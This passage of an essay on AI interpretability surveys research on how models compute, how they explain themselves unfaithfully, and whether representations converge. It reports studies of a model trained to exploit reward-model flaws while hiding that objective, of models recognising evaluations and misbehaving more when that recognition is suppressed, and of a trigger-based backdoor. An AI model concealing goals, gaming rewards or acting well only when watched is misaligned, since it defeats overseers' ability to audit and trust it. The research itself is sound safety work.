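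Kumar and colleagues suspect that large language models are fractured too, but here they have to argue from behaviour. In three attempts at each question, GPT-3 always gave the right total for three pencils, two pens and four erasers, but always gave the wrong total for three chickens, two ducks and four geese. GPT-4 got both right. They acknowledge that GPT-4 could have one general way of counting, or separate ways that all happen to work.

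### How a model adds, and how it explains its answer

The evidence Kumar and colleagues cite includes *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025), which traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One set of features estimated the sum at about 92. Another computed its last digit, 5, from the final digits 6 and 9. Together these gave 95.

When the researchers asked the model how it had reached the answer, it described the method taught in schools, which is to add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the one, then add the tens. This is a correct way to get 95, but the researchers found no sign that the model had used it. A language model can learn to explain addition from texts in which people explain it, and can learn to add in some other way during the same training. The explanation also came after the answer, so it can't have helped to produce it. An observer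 therefore needs to check the explanation against the internals, like any other behaviour.

Kumar and colleagues count the two-part method as fractured, since a single procedure would be enough. The same study contains some evidence against this reading, because the features that handled a 6 and a 9 were also active in different kinds of text, such as one where the model had to work out a journal's year from its volume number. Reusing one component for the same calculation in different contexts is closer to what Kumar and colleagues call unified.

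### Auditing a model with a hidden objective

A model's account of its own workings is even less useful if its training discouraged an honest one. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) built such a model for *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*. They trained it on invented documents about flaws in reward models, the systems that score a language model's answers during training. According to one document, reward models gave higher scores to recipes containing chocolate. They then trained the model to exploit some of these supposed flaws without revealing it. The model also exploited others that it had only read about. In most conversations it behaved like an ordinary assistant.

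Four teams, who did not know the objective, had three days to find out what was wrong with the model. The three teams that had its weights and training data discovered the objective. The fourth, which could only exchange messages with the model, did not discover it.

The result fits the idea that behaviour alone is a poor guide, but it is weak evidence for examining internals in particular. Only one team worked without access, and it may have failed because of bad luck or a poor choice of questions. The successful teams also had the documents that described the flaws in plain words. Some used sparse autoencoders to find suspicious features in the activations, but searching the training data, which outsiders rarely have, also worked.

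### Models that recognise tests

An auditor who can only send messages has a further problem if the model can tell an audit from ordinary use. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham and colleagues (2025) asked models to judge whether each of 1,000 prompts and transcripts came from a test or from real use. Given one random test and one random real conversation, Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the test as more test-like 83% of the time, compared with 92% for the people in the study.

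This shows that a model can recognise tests when asked to, not that it does so unprompted or behaves differently as a result. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025) comes closer to showing both. The model sometimes remarked, unprompted, that it seemed to be in a test. When researchers suppressed internal features associated with this suspicion, the model misbehaved more often in some cases. Suppressing a feature can have side effects, so the loss of suspicion may not fully explain the extra misbehaviour.

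A model that behaves well only when it detects a test will pass any number of tests that it recognises. It resembles the model that wrote secure code until the year in its prompt changed, except that its trigger is the absence of signs of a test. Making the tests more realistic would help, but an auditor can't confirm from the model's answers alone that a test was realistic enough.

### When function and representation come apart

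The matching pairs so far have come from particular networks. In *Not all solutions are created equal*, Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025) worked out every possible case for one simple type of network, which has two layers of weights and no nonlinear steps. The first layer turns the input into hidden activations, and the second turns these into the output. Braun and colleagues call the mapping from input to output the network's *function* and the pattern of hidden activations its *representation*.

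A tiny network with two hidden neurons can produce the same outputs from different internal representations. It has one input for "robin" and one for "sparrow", and should output 1 for either. In the first version, each bird activates its own neuron, and the output adds the two neurons together. In the second, both birds activate the same neuron, the other neuron does nothing, and the output copies the active one. Both versions add their two inputs, so their outputs match for every possible input, but the first represents the birds as unrelated while the second represents them as the same.

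Braun and colleagues proved that if a network only has to get its training examples right, its hidden activations can take almost any form. They chose weights that solved a task about object categories but arranged the objects' activations in the outline of an elephant. A researcher who measured which objects had similar activations would therefore have learned nothing about the categories.

Generalising well doesn't force a network's representation to reflect the task, because any function that gives the best results on new data can have many different representations. Resistance to random errors in the input doesn't force this either, since the two bird networks pass on such errors in exactly the same way.

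Random errors in the weights affect the two bird networks differently. Suppose every weight is off by a small random amount with variance *σ*². For small errors, the variance of the output for one bird is *σ*² times the sum of the squares of that bird's hidden activations and the squares of the output weights. This sum is 1 + 2 = 3 in the first network and 1 + 1 = 2 in the second. The second is more robust because the birds share a neuron, so there are fewer output weights that can be wrong. Braun and colleagues prove more generally that the networks most robust to errors in the weights all have the same similarities between their hidden activations. The training data determines these similarities, and only the orientation of the activations as a whole can vary.

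No full proof exists for nonlinear networks, so they tested one with 1,024 hidden neurons that recognised handwritten digits. They altered its weights until its activations for 1,024 training images formed a picture of two elephants, while it still assigned every training image to the same digit as before. They also added idle neurons, duplicated neurons and rescaled weights without changing the output at all. As in the linear case, these altered networks lost accuracy faster than the originals when the weights were noisy, although the duplicated neurons averaged out some of the noise.

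Two networks with the same function can therefore have unrelated representations. If their representations match, something besides the function has probably constrained them. Braun and colleagues suggest that ordinary training could do this when it favours small weights, which would also make the networks more robust.

### Do large models converge?

Many trained networks seem to have similar representations. Huh, Cheung and colleagues argue in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024) that these representations are becoming more similar over time. They report that as vision models and language models get larger, the two kinds become more alike in which things they represent as similar. For example, if a language model represents a caption about a dog as closer to one about a wolf than to one about a car, a vision model will tend to represent the corresponding photographs the same way.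 Huh and colleagues suggest that the models are approaching a shared statistical model of reality, which they compare to Plato's ideal forms.

*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence "already overwhelming", but adds that there is no consensus on what the models are converging to. Other papers from 2026 question how far the evidence goes. The answer depends heavily on how researchers measure similarity. One measure counts how many of each item's nearest neighbours are the same in both models. Another, *centred kernel alignment*, compares the similarities between all pairs of items at once.

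Larger models could score higher on such measures partly by chance. If a researcher compares every layer of one model with every layer of another and keeps the best match, models with more layers have more opportunities for a lucky one. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) therefore corrected the scores for chance. Shi, Han and colleagues report in *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) that the agreement about neighbours still grew with model size after this correction, but most of the growth in centred kernel alignment disappeared. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* concluded that the models converge only on local neighbourhoods. Shi and colleagues reply that the correction itself may have removed the growth in centred kernel alignment, because of how it treats the best match over many layers. They consider it an open question whether the models also converge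 on the overall arrangement.

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) finds that models' representations are similar in the broad pattern of links between items, as well as in local neighbourhoods. But the convergence weakens as the requirements for matching distances become stricter. The best-supported claim is therefore the fairly modest one that larger models are more alike in which items they place near each other, but not necessarily in how far apart they place them.

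Even a perfect match would not show what the models represent. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that measures based on correlation can't determine this, because the same activations may correlate with several properties. If every dog in a set of photographs is outdoors, two models could group the photographs identically, one by animal and the other by background. The paper suggests studying how a model uses its representations in a task.

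A match is even weaker evidence about the algorithm. Zhong's clock and pizza networks both start by arranging the numbers in circles but, according to Zhong, then use the circles differently. Braun and colleagues showed that two networks can have the same hidden activations but compute different functions because their later weights differ. In their simulations, how well one network's activations predicted another's depended more on the type of solution each had found than on whether they computed the same function. Nayebi's theorem about minimal memories has a similar limit, since agents with matching memories may still use them in different procedures.

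Different representations don't imply different algorithms either, because reordering a network's neurons changes how its activations look but not the calculation.

Similar representations still help a researcher look for the algorithm. If two maze-solving networks arranged the cells of a maze in the same way, a method for reading positions from one might also work on the other. The researcher could then change the encoded position in each network and compare how the later layers responded. This might show that one network fills in dead ends while the other compares routes, a difference that measuring the similarity of their maps would not reveal.
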